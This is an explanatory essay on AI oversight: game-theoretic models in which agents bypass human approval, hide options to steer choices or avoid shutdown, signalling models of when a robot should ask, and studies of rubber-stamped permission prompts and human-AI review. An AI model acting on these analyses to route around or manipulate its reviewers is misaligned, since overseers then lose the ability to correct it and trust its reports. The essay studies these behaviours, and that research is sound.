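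Whether the agent has really withheld information depends on what the human knows about its plan. The short list is less informative than the full one if she knows only that versions are missing, but it shows her which versions will work if she knows that the agent removes exactly the incompatible ones. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a second definition of interference, which applies to whole policies instead of single actions. They prove that there is always an optimal policy pair that avoids interference in this second sense. They also prove that the agent never needs to interfere, even in the first sense, if it has no private information or can tell the human everything it knows. They doubt that real communication meets this standard, since messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

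An agent may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, she chooses between two computers on a shared cluster, and the agent will later make a similar choice for her. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand of ordinary processor. If both machines have ordinary processors, her choice shows only which brand she likes. The agent can learn more by making one of them look like a graphics machine. She might then miss out on the brand she prefers, which is worth 1 to her, but the agent's later choice is worth 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This counts as interference in both senses. She could avoid it by agreeing with the agent on a code in which picking the first machine means "I prefer graphics processors", but few people would use their own choices that way. The agent would not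 need to interfere if the two could tell each other what they know.

Human error gives the agent another motive, even when neither side has private information. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. She can learn which setting is right from either a full manual or a short summary, but only the manual includes its value. If she follows the softmax rule with an error parameter of 1, as Emmons and colleagues assume, she averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When she learns from the manual that the right setting is worth only 1, she picks the wrong one 27 percent of the time. With the summary, she always expects the right setting to be worth 4 and errs less than 2 percent of the time. The summary's advantage is small and depends on this model of error, which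 Emmons and colleagues did not test on people.

They also simulated a choice among five products, running 30,000 trials for each setting. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers, one visible to the human and one that the agent might see. The agent could hide some products from her, which kept her from choosing bad ones but also wasted what she knew about the hidden products. An agent with no private information did worse with each product it hid. Hiding products became more useful as the agent knew more. When the human chose almost at random, the agent did best by hiding four of the five products, making the choice itself.

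Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the agent's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, but someone who doesn't know the policy and believes what the cluster displays is misled. The researchers conclude that not all interference is bad, and suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. These safeguards seem especially important for approval, since an agent that controls what a reviewer sees can also influence what she approves.

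### Is bypassing review harmful?

Taken literally, the file-deletion game gives the human no reason to object, because the payoff is her own and she gets 1.75 instead of 1. An agent that asked every time would be more obedient but less useful to her.

Garber and colleagues respond that it helps to know what makes an agent avoid shutdown, whether or not shutdown would be good. This is a reason to study bypassing, but it doesn't show that bypassing is harmful. Their stronger answer is that the model's payoff, which the two parties choose their plans to maximize, may leave out some of what the human cares about. They cite work showing that standard payoff functions cannot express some kinds of preference.

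Suppose we change the example so that legacy code on version 2.0 also destroys a backup, making the true payoff there −9. The human knows this, but the agent's payoff function still gives −1. The agent runs legacy code without asking, as before, and the true average is (3 − 9 + 5)/4 = −0.25. If it had to ask every time, she would refuse on both versions and get 0. In the original example, the agent bypassed her because it correctly inferred that any refusal of legacy code would be a mistake. With the wrong payoff function, it infers this just as confidently, but the inference is false.

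*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids the problem by ranking deference above success at the task. In a modified version of this game, its agent always asks, whatever either party has observed, so telling the human more can never make it ask less. Always asking in the original file-deletion game would lower the payoff from 1.75 to 1. But the modified game also lets the agent send messages and rewards it for truthful ones. If a message can name the type of code, always asking yields a payoff of 2, so deference doesn't lower the payoff.

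The same work proves that accepting correction and being beneficial are logically independent. An agent that always defers can still do harm on average if the human approves bad actions, and an agent that ignores her can do good. Its guarantee that the agent is beneficial therefore requires that the human stop the agent whenever her information favors stopping, and that switching off do no harm on average in the game.

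### Assumptions behind the results

The file-deletion game has no penalty for review, which makes asking look better than it often is. If each request lowered the payoff by c, asking every time would yield 1 − c, and the mixed plan would yield 1.75 − c/2 because it asks only half the time. If c were above 2.5, the agent would do better not to ask even about modern code.

The parties must also know the game they are playing, including the probabilities. Suppose 80 percent of computers had moved to version 2.0 but the agent still thought the two versions were equally common. It would expect to gain 1 from running legacy code without asking, but would lose 0.2 on average. Common payoffs also matter, because an agent with aims of its own might bypass the human when she would be right to refuse.

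Even with all of this in place, the best plan can be hard to find. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy pair reaches a given payoff is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Their proof uses the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. In the corresponding game, the human and the agent each see one point. Acting earns a reward if the two points are linked and a ruinous penalty if they are the same point. The agent asks for approval when it sees a point in one group, and the human approves when she sees a point in the other, so finding a good plan means finding a good division. If the human ignores the meaning of requests, however, it is easy to compute what she will do and then the agent's best response.

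The game also lasts only one round, so the parties can't learn each other's habits. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study repeated play in a related setting where only the human sees the state of the world and the agent sees only her actions. Their algorithms run in polynomial time, and over many rounds the pair's average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best joint plan would earn. Tong's two-sided game covers the case they leave out, where the agent also has private information, and allows for repeated rounds and a penalty for asking.

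## The warehouse robot: a warning the supervisor does not heed

In Tong's main example, a wheeled robot arm moves items from shelves to conveyors in a warehouse, supervised by a floor operator with no background in robotics. The robot proposes to fetch an item from a top shelf at high speed with a long-reach grasp. Its cameras and force sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed and that this grasp will topple the stack into the aisle. The operator can't see this from the floor, but she knows how she weighs speed against accidents, which the robot does not know.

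The robot can either "play", which means carrying out the proposal, or ask. At the same moment, the operator chooses whether to trust the robot or oversee it. If the robot asks, she can halt the retrieval if she chose to oversee, but it goes ahead if she chose to trust. If the robot plays, she cannot intervene. The robot and the operator receive the same payoff, and each request lowers it by 100. Overseeing does not lower the payoff in this example, although the model allows for that.

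The robot's knowledge determines how likely each outcome is, and the operator's preferences determine what each outcome is worth.

| What the operator sees | Chance if the bracket is failing | Chance if the rack is sound | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | 70% | 0% | −1,000 |
| Item dropped | 20% | 0% | −700 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 10% | 5% | 0 |
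| Pick 30 percent faster | 0% | 80% | +500 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | 0% | 15% | +200 |

Multiplying each chance by its value and adding the results gives −700 − 140 = −840 for a failing bracket and 400 + 30 = +430 for a sound rack. Neither party could do this calculation alone. Tong also gives a software version, in which a non-technical chief executive supervises a coding agent. The agent has found that its proposed change to the login system will expose a hidden bug.

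### Two thresholds

Let q be the probability that the operator assigns to a hazard before the robot does anything. In the example q is 0.30, so she expects the retrieval to be worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49. If a request does not change her belief, she trusts the robot even when it asks. The robot can predict that a request would lower the payoff by 100 and prevent nothing, so it carries out a retrieval that it knows will probably bring down the stack.

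Tong calls an operator who decides on her prior belief alone "myopic". She expects (1 − q) × 430 − q × 840 = 430 − 1,270q, which is negative only if

q > q* = 430/1,270 ≈ 0.34.

The robot has a threshold of its own, because it doesn't know which type of operator it is working for. One type would object to a retrieval from a failing bracket. The other values the retrieval at zero or more even then, perhaps because the stock on that rack is due to be scrapped. Let b be the probability that the robot assigns to the objecting type, which is 0.5 in the example. Suppose that an objecting operator would halt the retrieval if asked. A request about a failing bracket then costs 100 for certain and saves 840 with probability b, so it is worthwhile if

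b > b* = 100/840 ≈ 0.12.

Now suppose that the robot asks only about failing brackets and that the operator knows this. Once she receives a request, the probability of a hazard is 1, whatever it was before. An objecting operator compares −840 with 0 and halts the retrieval. The threshold q* has vanished, because it marked the point at which her prior belief alone would make her intervene, and she no longer relies on that belief. The prior still determines how often the warning is useful. Compared with a robot that always plays, the average gain per retrieval is

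q × (840b − 100) = 0.30 × (420 − 100) = 96.

Tong proves that no other pair of rules does better. If the robot also asked about every sound rack, it would incur the penalty for those requests too, and the probability of a hazard after a request would fall back to 0.30. Asking at random about some racks cannot help either, because the gain is a convex function of the probabilities of asking and so reaches its maximum when each probability is 0 or 1.

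### The region of avoidable harm

Both b and q range from 0 to 1. Under the best joint plan, the robot warns of failing brackets whenever b is above 0.12. With a myopic operator, it warns only if q is also above 0.34. When b is above 0.12 and q is below 0.34, the robot knows that the retrieval is harmful and that asking would be worthwhile if the operator understood the request, but the harm occurs anyway.

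The example lies just inside this strip. If the operator had been slightly more pessimistic and put the chance of a hazard at 0.35, she would have expected a loss of 14.5 and been ready to halt any retrieval the robot asked about. Since the robot would have asked only about failing brackets, she would have avoided the accident and gained the full benefit without ever treating a request as a warning.

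The problem remains even when hazards are rarer. If one rack in a hundred had a failing bracket, a myopic operator would expect +417 and trust the robot with more confidence. The convention would be worth only 3.2 per retrieval because there would be fewer accidents to prevent, but the robot would still carry out the dangerous retrievals without asking.

Some of the harm also comes from the interface. Tong's robot cannot abandon a retrieval, because its proposals are fixed in the model and it chooses only whether to ask. Suppose it could stop by itself for a payoff of 0, like the agent in the file-deletion game, and let v be the value of a retrieval from a failing bracket to an operator who would not object. With b = 0.5, playing is worth (v − 840)/2. If v is below 840, the robot would stop rather than play, and the stack would stay up even if the operator ignored every request. Asking an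 operator who understands is worth v/2 − 100, which is better than stopping only if v is above 200. For smaller v, the option to ask adds nothing, and the gain of 96 exists only because the robot has no other way to prevent the accident.

### Two equilibria

It is an equilibrium for the robot to ask only about failing brackets and for an operator who objects to halt it when asked. If she trusted the robot instead, she would lose 840 each time it asked. If the robot stopped asking about failing brackets, it would lose an average of 320 on each one. If it started asking about sound racks, it would lose 100 on each request and half of the operators would block a gain of 430, for an average loss of 315.

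"Never ask, always trust" is also an equilibrium, although both parties prefer the first equilibrium. As with the contractor and the owner who signs everything, neither party gains by changing its behavior alone, and a robot that began to ask would lose 100 each time.

In *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, Varaiya (1972) distinguishes a team's optimal rule from a "person-by-person satisfactory" rule, which no member can improve alone. The two coincide under suitable convexity and differentiability conditions, but they can differ when each member makes a yes-or-no choice, as the robot and the operator do.

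The failure therefore comes from inference and coordination. The robot and the operator already want the same outcome, so making the robot care more about the operator's payoff would not help. Incentives would also matter if the agent had reason to mislead. If an objecting operator halts the retrieval with probability h when asked, a request about a failing bracket is worthwhile only if 0.5 × h × 840 exceeds 100, so the robot must believe that h is above 24 percent. The operator, in turn, must believe that more than 34 percent of requests concern real hazards.

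The robot and the operator might reason their way out of the bad equilibrium without a prior agreement. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, explains a test called the intuitive criterion, which Cho and Kreps proposed in 1987. Under this test, an observer who sees an unexpected move should rule out every type that could not have gained from it. Suppose the robot never asks, and one day a request arrives. A robot facing a sound rack would not have sent it, since it would lose 100 even if the operator let the retrieval go ahead. A robot facing a failing bracket would gain 320 on average if objecting operators halted. An objecting operator should therefore conclude that the bracket is failing and halt. This gives the robot a reason to ask, so the "never ask, always trust" equilibrium fails the test.

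The argument depends on requests having a cost. If they were free, a robot with a sound rack would lose nothing by asking an operator who trusted it. The operator could then no longer rule out a sound rack when the robot asked, and the bad equilibrium would pass the test. A small cost therefore makes a request more credible, even though the robot and the operator have no conflict of interest.

The test also assumes the operator knows that the robot shares her payoff, that it can detect a hazard, and that requests are costly to it. Wolitzky notes that the criterion relies on an imagined speech in which the sender explains why the receiver should believe the signal, and he reports the objection that a model ought to include such speeches if players can make them. He also discusses a variant in which the receiver must incur a small cost to observe the signal. The bad equilibrium is stable in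 that variant because an operator who never receives requests has no reason to watch for them, and the robot has no reason to send a request she won't notice.

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) gives an example in which sender and receiver have identical interests, but the same message can be interpreted in more than one way. Both types of sender would prefer to use it if they could be sure of being understood. Since they can't, the uninformative equilibrium is the more plausible prediction. The warehouse robot's request is less ambiguous, because asking only about sound racks would cost 100 each time and prevent no accidents. But a request is still only one bit, and the operator has to learn what it means from a manual, a label on the screen or experience.

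### How needless requests destroy the warning

Suppose the robot asks about every failing bracket and a fraction r of sound racks, and the operator knows this. By Bayes' rule, as in the contractor example, the probability of a hazard after a request is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.70r). While she still heeds requests, each needless one loses an average of 315, so the gain per retrieval is 96 − 220.5r.

| Share of sound racks the robot asks about | Chance of a hazard after a request | An objecting operator's response | Average gain over always playing |
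|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | Halts | 96 |
| 10% | 81% | Halts | 74 |
| 25% | 63% | Halts | 41 |
| 50% | 46% | Halts | −14 |
| 100% | 30% | Trusts | −100 |

The requests do more harm than good once r exceeds 44 percent, because the supervisor halts too many safe retrievals. Above 84 percent, she ignores the requests, and the robot spends resources on warnings that prevent nothing.

The robot has much less room for error when hazards are rare. If one rack in a hundred has a failing bracket, asking about just over 1 percent of the sound racks cancels the gain, and at about 2 percent a rational operator ignores every request. A robot that asks "to be safe" can therefore make its warnings useless even if it rarely asks.

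Alarm designers have a reason to accept this danger. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, they usually set thresholds very low so as to miss few critical events, and most of the resulting alarms are false. Operators then respond more slowly or less often, which is known as the cry-wolf phenomenon. In the experiment reported in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received two true alarms moved over faster at the third than drivers who had received any false ones. One false alarm slowed drivers as much as two did, whereas a driver who updated by Bayes' rule would normally become more doubtful with each one.

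Other driving research is less consistent. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low, and some earlier simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

AI coding agents that ask permission for individual commands provide a closer parallel. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, which the testers stopped 13.6 percent of the time. The rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. At 13.6 percent, and with the warehouse's costs, the robot would do better not to ask.

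Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Unlike in Tong's example, the danger was visible in the prompt, so the testers did not have to infer anything from the fact that the agent had asked. Many had probably stopped reading closely, a failure that Tong's model does not include.

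Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving instead of growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

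The coding data offer some support for Tong's suggestion to keep requests scarce. The same company's users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent submits for approval and 3 percent of individual permission requests. But people may reject a plan simply because they want something else, so the difference does not show how many dangers they catch.

### Learning from accidents or paying to signal

In the repeated version of Tong's game, the hazard is present either in every round or in none. A myopic operator who starts below q* can learn about the hazard from what happens when the robot plays.

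It is convenient to measure her belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a hazard divided by the probability of no hazard. Let L be the distance in log-odds from her initial belief to q*, which is 0.18 in the example. Let η be the average amount by which one retrieval raises her log-odds when the hazard is real. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two hypotheses. Her belief rises by η per retrieval on average, so it needs about L/η retrievals to cover the distance. It may overshoot, but by no more than M, the largest rise that any single outcome can cause. Tong proves that

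L/η ≤ expected number of retrievals ≤ (L + M)/η.

These bounds require every outcome to be possible with both a sound rack and a failing bracket. The warehouse example does not meet this condition, because a sound rack never leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item, so either one proves the hazard. A normal pick, the only other outcome, is twice as likely with a failing bracket as with a sound rack, so it raises the supervisor's belief that the bracket is failing from 0.30 to 0.46. One retrieval is therefore always enough to move her belief past the threshold, at an average loss of 840.

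Subtler faults take longer to detect. Suppose incidents occur in 20 percent of retrievals with a fault and 10 percent without one, and that an incident has a payoff of −11,000 and a smooth pick +1,700. The expected payoffs are still −840 and +430, so q* does not change. But η is now only 0.044, and the expected wait is between 4 and 20 retrievals by the bounds, with an average loss of 840 on each.

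Alternatively, the robot can accept a loss in order to signal. Tong considers a robot that asks in every round when there is a hazard and never asks otherwise. The operator has already chosen to trust the robot when the first request arrives, so the first accident still happens. She then knows about the hazard and, if she is the objecting type, halts every later retrieval. An operator who responded to the request immediately would avoid the first accident too.

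Let γ be the discount factor, the weight of next round's payoff relative to this round's. A request in every round costs 100/(1 − γ) in total. From the second round on, the requests save 840 per round if she is the objecting type, for an expected total of b × γ × 840/(1 − γ). Signalling therefore beats playing forever if

b > b*/γ.

With γ = 0.9, the threshold rises from 0.12 to 0.13. It is always higher than b*, because the robot's losses begin one round before the benefit arrives.

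Tong does not claim that this is the best way to signal. Under this policy, the robot keeps asking an operator even after she has let a known hazard go ahead, which shows that she does not object. If it stopped asking her at that point, signalling to such operators would take at most two requests, and the threshold at γ = 0.9 would drop to about 0.03.

Tong also does not establish whether signalling is better than learning from accidents. In the warehouse example it is worse, because one retrieval changes the supervisor's mind whether or not the robot signals. A robot that plays once and then starts asking reaches the same position without the penalty for the first request. With the subtler fault, she would change her mind after one harmful retrieval if the robot signalled, but only after at least four, on average, if it did not.

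Open problems include how best to combine the two methods over many rounds and what happens if the two parties' private facts are correlated, as they would be if the most cautious operators worked with the oldest racks. Tong's results on repeated play also don't cover lasting physical changes, such as a bracket that weakens with every retrieval. The hazard is permanent in this model, so an operator can learn about the next retrieval from each accident. If every retrieval involved a different rack with its own independent 30 percent risk, an operator who already knew that rate would learn nothing about the next rack from an accident, and only a shared understanding of requests would help.

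### The same interface without private types

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) uses the same four choices in a model where the situation changes from step to step but neither party has private information. The human and the agent may have different rewards. The main result is that, under two conditions, the agent can switch from asking to playing in one situation without making the human worse off, provided the switch does not make the agent worse off and the human's behavior stays the same.

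The first condition is that the interaction is a Markov potential game. In such a game, there is a single function Φ of both parties' policies, and whenever one party alone changes its policy, its expected payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. The human's payoff then equals Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy. The second condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

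If the agent does at least as well after the switch, Φ has not fallen. The human's payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in the remainder. Neither change is negative, so the human's payoff does not fall.

Identical rewards satisfy both conditions, but they make the result trivial, because anything that benefits the agent benefits the human equally. Overman and Bayati also prove weaker versions. If the two parties' expected payoffs never differ by more than δ, a switch that gains the agent more than 2δ must also help the human. If each party's reward consists of a shared part and a private part no larger than κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's expected payoff by at most 4κ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is 400κ, so the guarantee is weak when future rewards are weighted heavily.

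The operator and the robot have identical payoffs in the warehouse game, and the accident can happen even when this kind of guarantee holds. If the operator always trusts the robot, a robot that stops asking about failing brackets raises both their payoffs by 100 for each request it skips, and the stack falls whether or not it asks. The theorem compares two policies for the robot while holding the operator's policy fixed, so it cannot show whether her trust is justified.

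"Never ask, always trust" can also be an equilibrium in the Oversight Game, even though both players can see the danger. With the shared reward that Overman and Bayati use, asking a human who trusts lowers the reward without changing the outcome, and so does overseeing an agent that never asks. They prove that if any pair of policies avoids all unsafe actions, there is a safe pair with the lowest possible oversight cost, and neither party can lower that cost alone without giving up safety. Their proof does not show that the parties will find this pair.

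In the experiments, the learners found good arrangements. An agent in a grid world followed a route it had learned before the designers added lava. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 for each request or act of oversight. The simulated human could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, while both players reduced their rate of intervention from about 50 percent to 28 percent.

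A second experiment used tasks for AI assistants, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models played both the agent and the human, and after training they were tested on 30 new tasks. The agent asked in 99.4 percent of risky situations and 3.9 percent of safe ones, and the simulated human's oversight followed nearly the same pattern. The designers had built the tasks so that the next step was always safe when the agent asked and the human oversaw. The results therefore show that two learners can coordinate on when to use review, but they do not show how well a real person would review.

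In the grid world, it probably helped that both players initially intervened about half the time, so the agent could often observe that asking worked. Ignoring later steps, asking at the edge of the lava is worthwhile if the human oversees more than one time in 500, since 0.1/50 = 0.002. For the warehouse robot, asking is worthwhile only if an operator who objects responds to at least 24 percent of its requests, and an operator who habitually approves everything may never give it a reason to start asking.

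## Real reviewers who know something the algorithm does not

Review is worthwhile in the off-switch games because the human knows something the agent does not and can apply it to the case under review. Radiology is a test of whether real people manage this, since a doctor often has the patient's history while an AI has only the image. For example, a cloudy patch on a chest X-ray probably means pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there has been no cough.

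Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to assess past patients from a pool of 324. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw the clinical history, an AI's predictions, both or neither. The AI estimated the probability of each condition from the X-ray alone. The researchers judged accuracy against the assessments of five experienced chest specialists, who had the X-rays and the histories but not the AI's predictions.

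The history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0 percent closer to that standard, so their private information was useful. The AI's predictions brought no significant improvement on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The radiologists did take the predictions into account, since seeing them narrowed the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18 percent. The predictions made the estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They made the estimates less accurate when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist was already confident without the AI's help that the condition was absent.

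A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided estimate was more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists. So each side had something to add, but the radiologists did not combine the two well. Accuracy was judged against the specialists' opinion rather than a confirmed diagnosis, and because the specialists had read the histories, this standard may favor radiologists who had read the histories too. The AI was an academic model from 2019, so the size of these effects could differ with a newer one.

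### Underweighting and double counting

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who updates by Bayes' rule. They used the equation

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the condition were present than if it were absent. For a perfect reasoner, b and d both equal 1, and the strength takes into account what the radiologist already knows. The best-fitting estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. With b at 0.26, radiologists treated AI evidence that should have multiplied the odds by 10 as if it should multiply them by 1.8.

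Underweighting the AI's prediction wastes information, but it cannot explain the harm. A radiologist who gives her own information full weight and the AI's too little adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If the AI's prediction changes her decision, it would also have changed the decision of a perfect reasoner with the same information.

The harm comes from reviewers treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when both have looked at the same image. This error is a form of correlation neglect, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) also includes in its model of people who combine private information with AI advice.

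Suppose one patient in five has a certain condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely with the condition as without it. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, or 50 percent. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, so it also reports 50 percent. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 50 percent. If she counts the shadow again, she multiplies the odds by another factor of four and gets 80 percent. Even with a weight of only 0.26 on the AI, she ends up at 59 percent.

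Double counting can also push the radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects one patient in ten, she puts its probability at 60 percent, and the AI reports 30 percent. The report should make her less confident, because if the condition were present, an image that worried her this much would normally get a higher figure from the AI. But she might take the report as further support, since 30 percent is three times the base rate.

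In 22.5 percent of the assessments, treating the AI's prediction as independent pointed in the wrong direction, and AI assistance increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall average error was 0.22. In another 25.1 percent, treating the prediction as independent pointed in the right direction without going too far, and assistance reduced the average error by 0.095. In the rest, it pointed in the right direction but went too far, and assistance increased the average error by 0.032. Weighted by frequency, the three effects nearly cancel.

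The radiologists knew that the AI used only the X-ray, and they had studied fifty sample cases with its predictions. Evidently, they still counted the same evidence twice.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that it is usually better to divide the cases between radiologists and the AI than to have a radiologist decide after seeing the AI's prediction. They calculated this for airspace opacity, the cloudy patch in the example above, at $10 per patient for a radiologist's time. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs enough, radiologists should handle 51 percent of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, they should be shown the prediction in every case they handled.

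*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) arrives at a similar division of labor for fact-checking. Participants responded too little to the AI, mainly because they overrated their own judgment and less because they distrusted it. The best policy lets the AI decide cases where it is confident and gives people those where it is uncertain. It also shows people the AI's prediction, unlike in most of the radiology cases, but this adds almost no benefit.

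### The same weight in every case

A person can also make mistakes when her knowledge and the machine's do not overlap at all. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which participants could see an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. They sometimes had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had such information. The paper calls this naive advice weighting and finds that it raised prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

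An invented example shows where the loss comes from. A shop manager and an algorithm both forecast weekly sales. For four products in five, the algorithm's forecast is exactly right. For the rest, a local event moves sales up or down by an amount that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 units. The manager knows which products have an event, and the algorithm does not. Her forecasts account for the events, but she reads ordinary sales data less well than the algorithm does, so each of her forecasts has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 units.

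By Bayes' rule, the best weight on her own forecast is V/(V + N), where V is the variance of the event's effect and N is the variance of her error. For a product with an event, this is 2,500/(2,500 + 400), or 86 percent. For any other product, V is zero, and so is the weight. If she has to use one weight for all products, the best choice is 500/(500 + 400), or 56 percent, because V averages 500 across them.

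| Typical error, in units | No event | Event | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 | 50 | 22.4 |
| Manager alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Constant weight of 56 percent | 11.1 | 24.8 | 14.9 |
| Weight chosen by Bayes' rule | 0 | 18.6 | 8.3 |

Averaging the two forecasts is more accurate than using either alone, which may be why the habit seems sensible. But the manager follows the algorithm too closely when she has something to add and too loosely when she doesn't. As a result, her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about 80 percent higher than it needs to be.

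The paper tested two remedies. Showing participants which features the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, reduced their error by 25 percent, presumably because they could see which of their facts the algorithm lacked. Another experiment reduced error by 34 percent by steering people away from averaging, so that they departed from the algorithm's prediction only because of their private information.

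*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking people for their own prediction with asking how far the algorithm should adjust its prediction for information it does not have. In its models, the second question works better because people make random errors. For example, if the manager erred only in reading ordinary sales data, she could report "no change" for most products and the exact effect of the event for the others, and the combined forecast would be perfect.

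An approval screen usually collects neither. It shows a proposal with a yes-or-no choice, so the reviewer has to form an overall judgment, even on matters that the machine judges better. Asking "do you know of anything about this project that would make the command harmful?" would be closer to the second remedy, though these experiments concerned numerical forecasts and did not test such prompts.

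### Overrides in courts and hospitals

Judges who decide on bail often see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. Whether their overrides help is hard to measure, because nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a statistical method to deal with these missing outcomes. They applied it to decisions in a US city, in data that begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

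Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10 percent outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, treats this second finding as suggestive because the sample contained only 62 judges. It raises the possibility that the successful judges are better at picking out the relevant facts from the additional information they have.

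If so, a court would gain by letting only those judges override the algorithm, but it would have to identify them first. Among the radiologists, 48 percent did better with the AI than without it, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis in which radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gained more from the AI.

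*Man and machine* also describes the first randomized trial of a bail risk score. Judges who received the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, and the trial found no effect. They may have followed it mostly when they would have made the same decision anyway, so the agreement rate is weak evidence of how much the score influenced them.

Agreement can also change a lot over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the AI's positive findings at first and 12 percent by the second year, though some still rejected half and others accepted nearly all.

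The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun to check its findings less carefully. The number of scans each one read per month nearly doubled over the period, which fits either explanation. Patient mortality did not change, which makes a large harm unlikely, but mortality is too coarse a measure to show how many diagnoses became better or worse.

### What an approval rate can show

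Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, and this figure is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose running a dangerous command does 100 units of harm, stopping a harmless one does 1, and answering each prompt does 0.1. Three hypothetical reviewers each see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands seen | Dangerous commands stopped | Net value of review |
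|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the dangerous commands | 30 | 30 | +2,900 |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 0.9 on average | −39 |
| Sees only harmless commands | 0 | 0 | −130 |

All three have an approval rate of 97 percent. At that rate, a reviewer can have stopped at most 30 dangerous commands in 1,000, and may have stopped none. The approval rate also depends on what the agent chooses to submit. In the file-deletion game, the human approves half of all requests whether the agent asks every time or only about modern code, although the first plan is worth 1 and the second 1.75.

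Users also decide which actions they are asked to approve. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The approval rate leaves out every action that these settings let through.

Planting commands known to be dangerous gives more direct evidence. In the test where paid testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, Anthropic's automatic check stopped 937. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943. By this measure, adding a human reviewer to the automatic check raises the share of dangerous commands stopped by about half a percentage point.

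However, the test measured attention more than private knowledge. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little chance to object for reasons only an owner would know, such as a disposable-looking folder holding the only copy of something.

People's reasons for interrupting an agent are better evidence that they know something it does not. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 interruptions. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), and another 17 percent of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

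Claude Code also stops on its own. In 35 percent of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13 percent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. It asked for approval or confirmation in only 11 percent. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Many of these questions let users explain what they want, which is hard to do in reply to a yes-or-no prompt.

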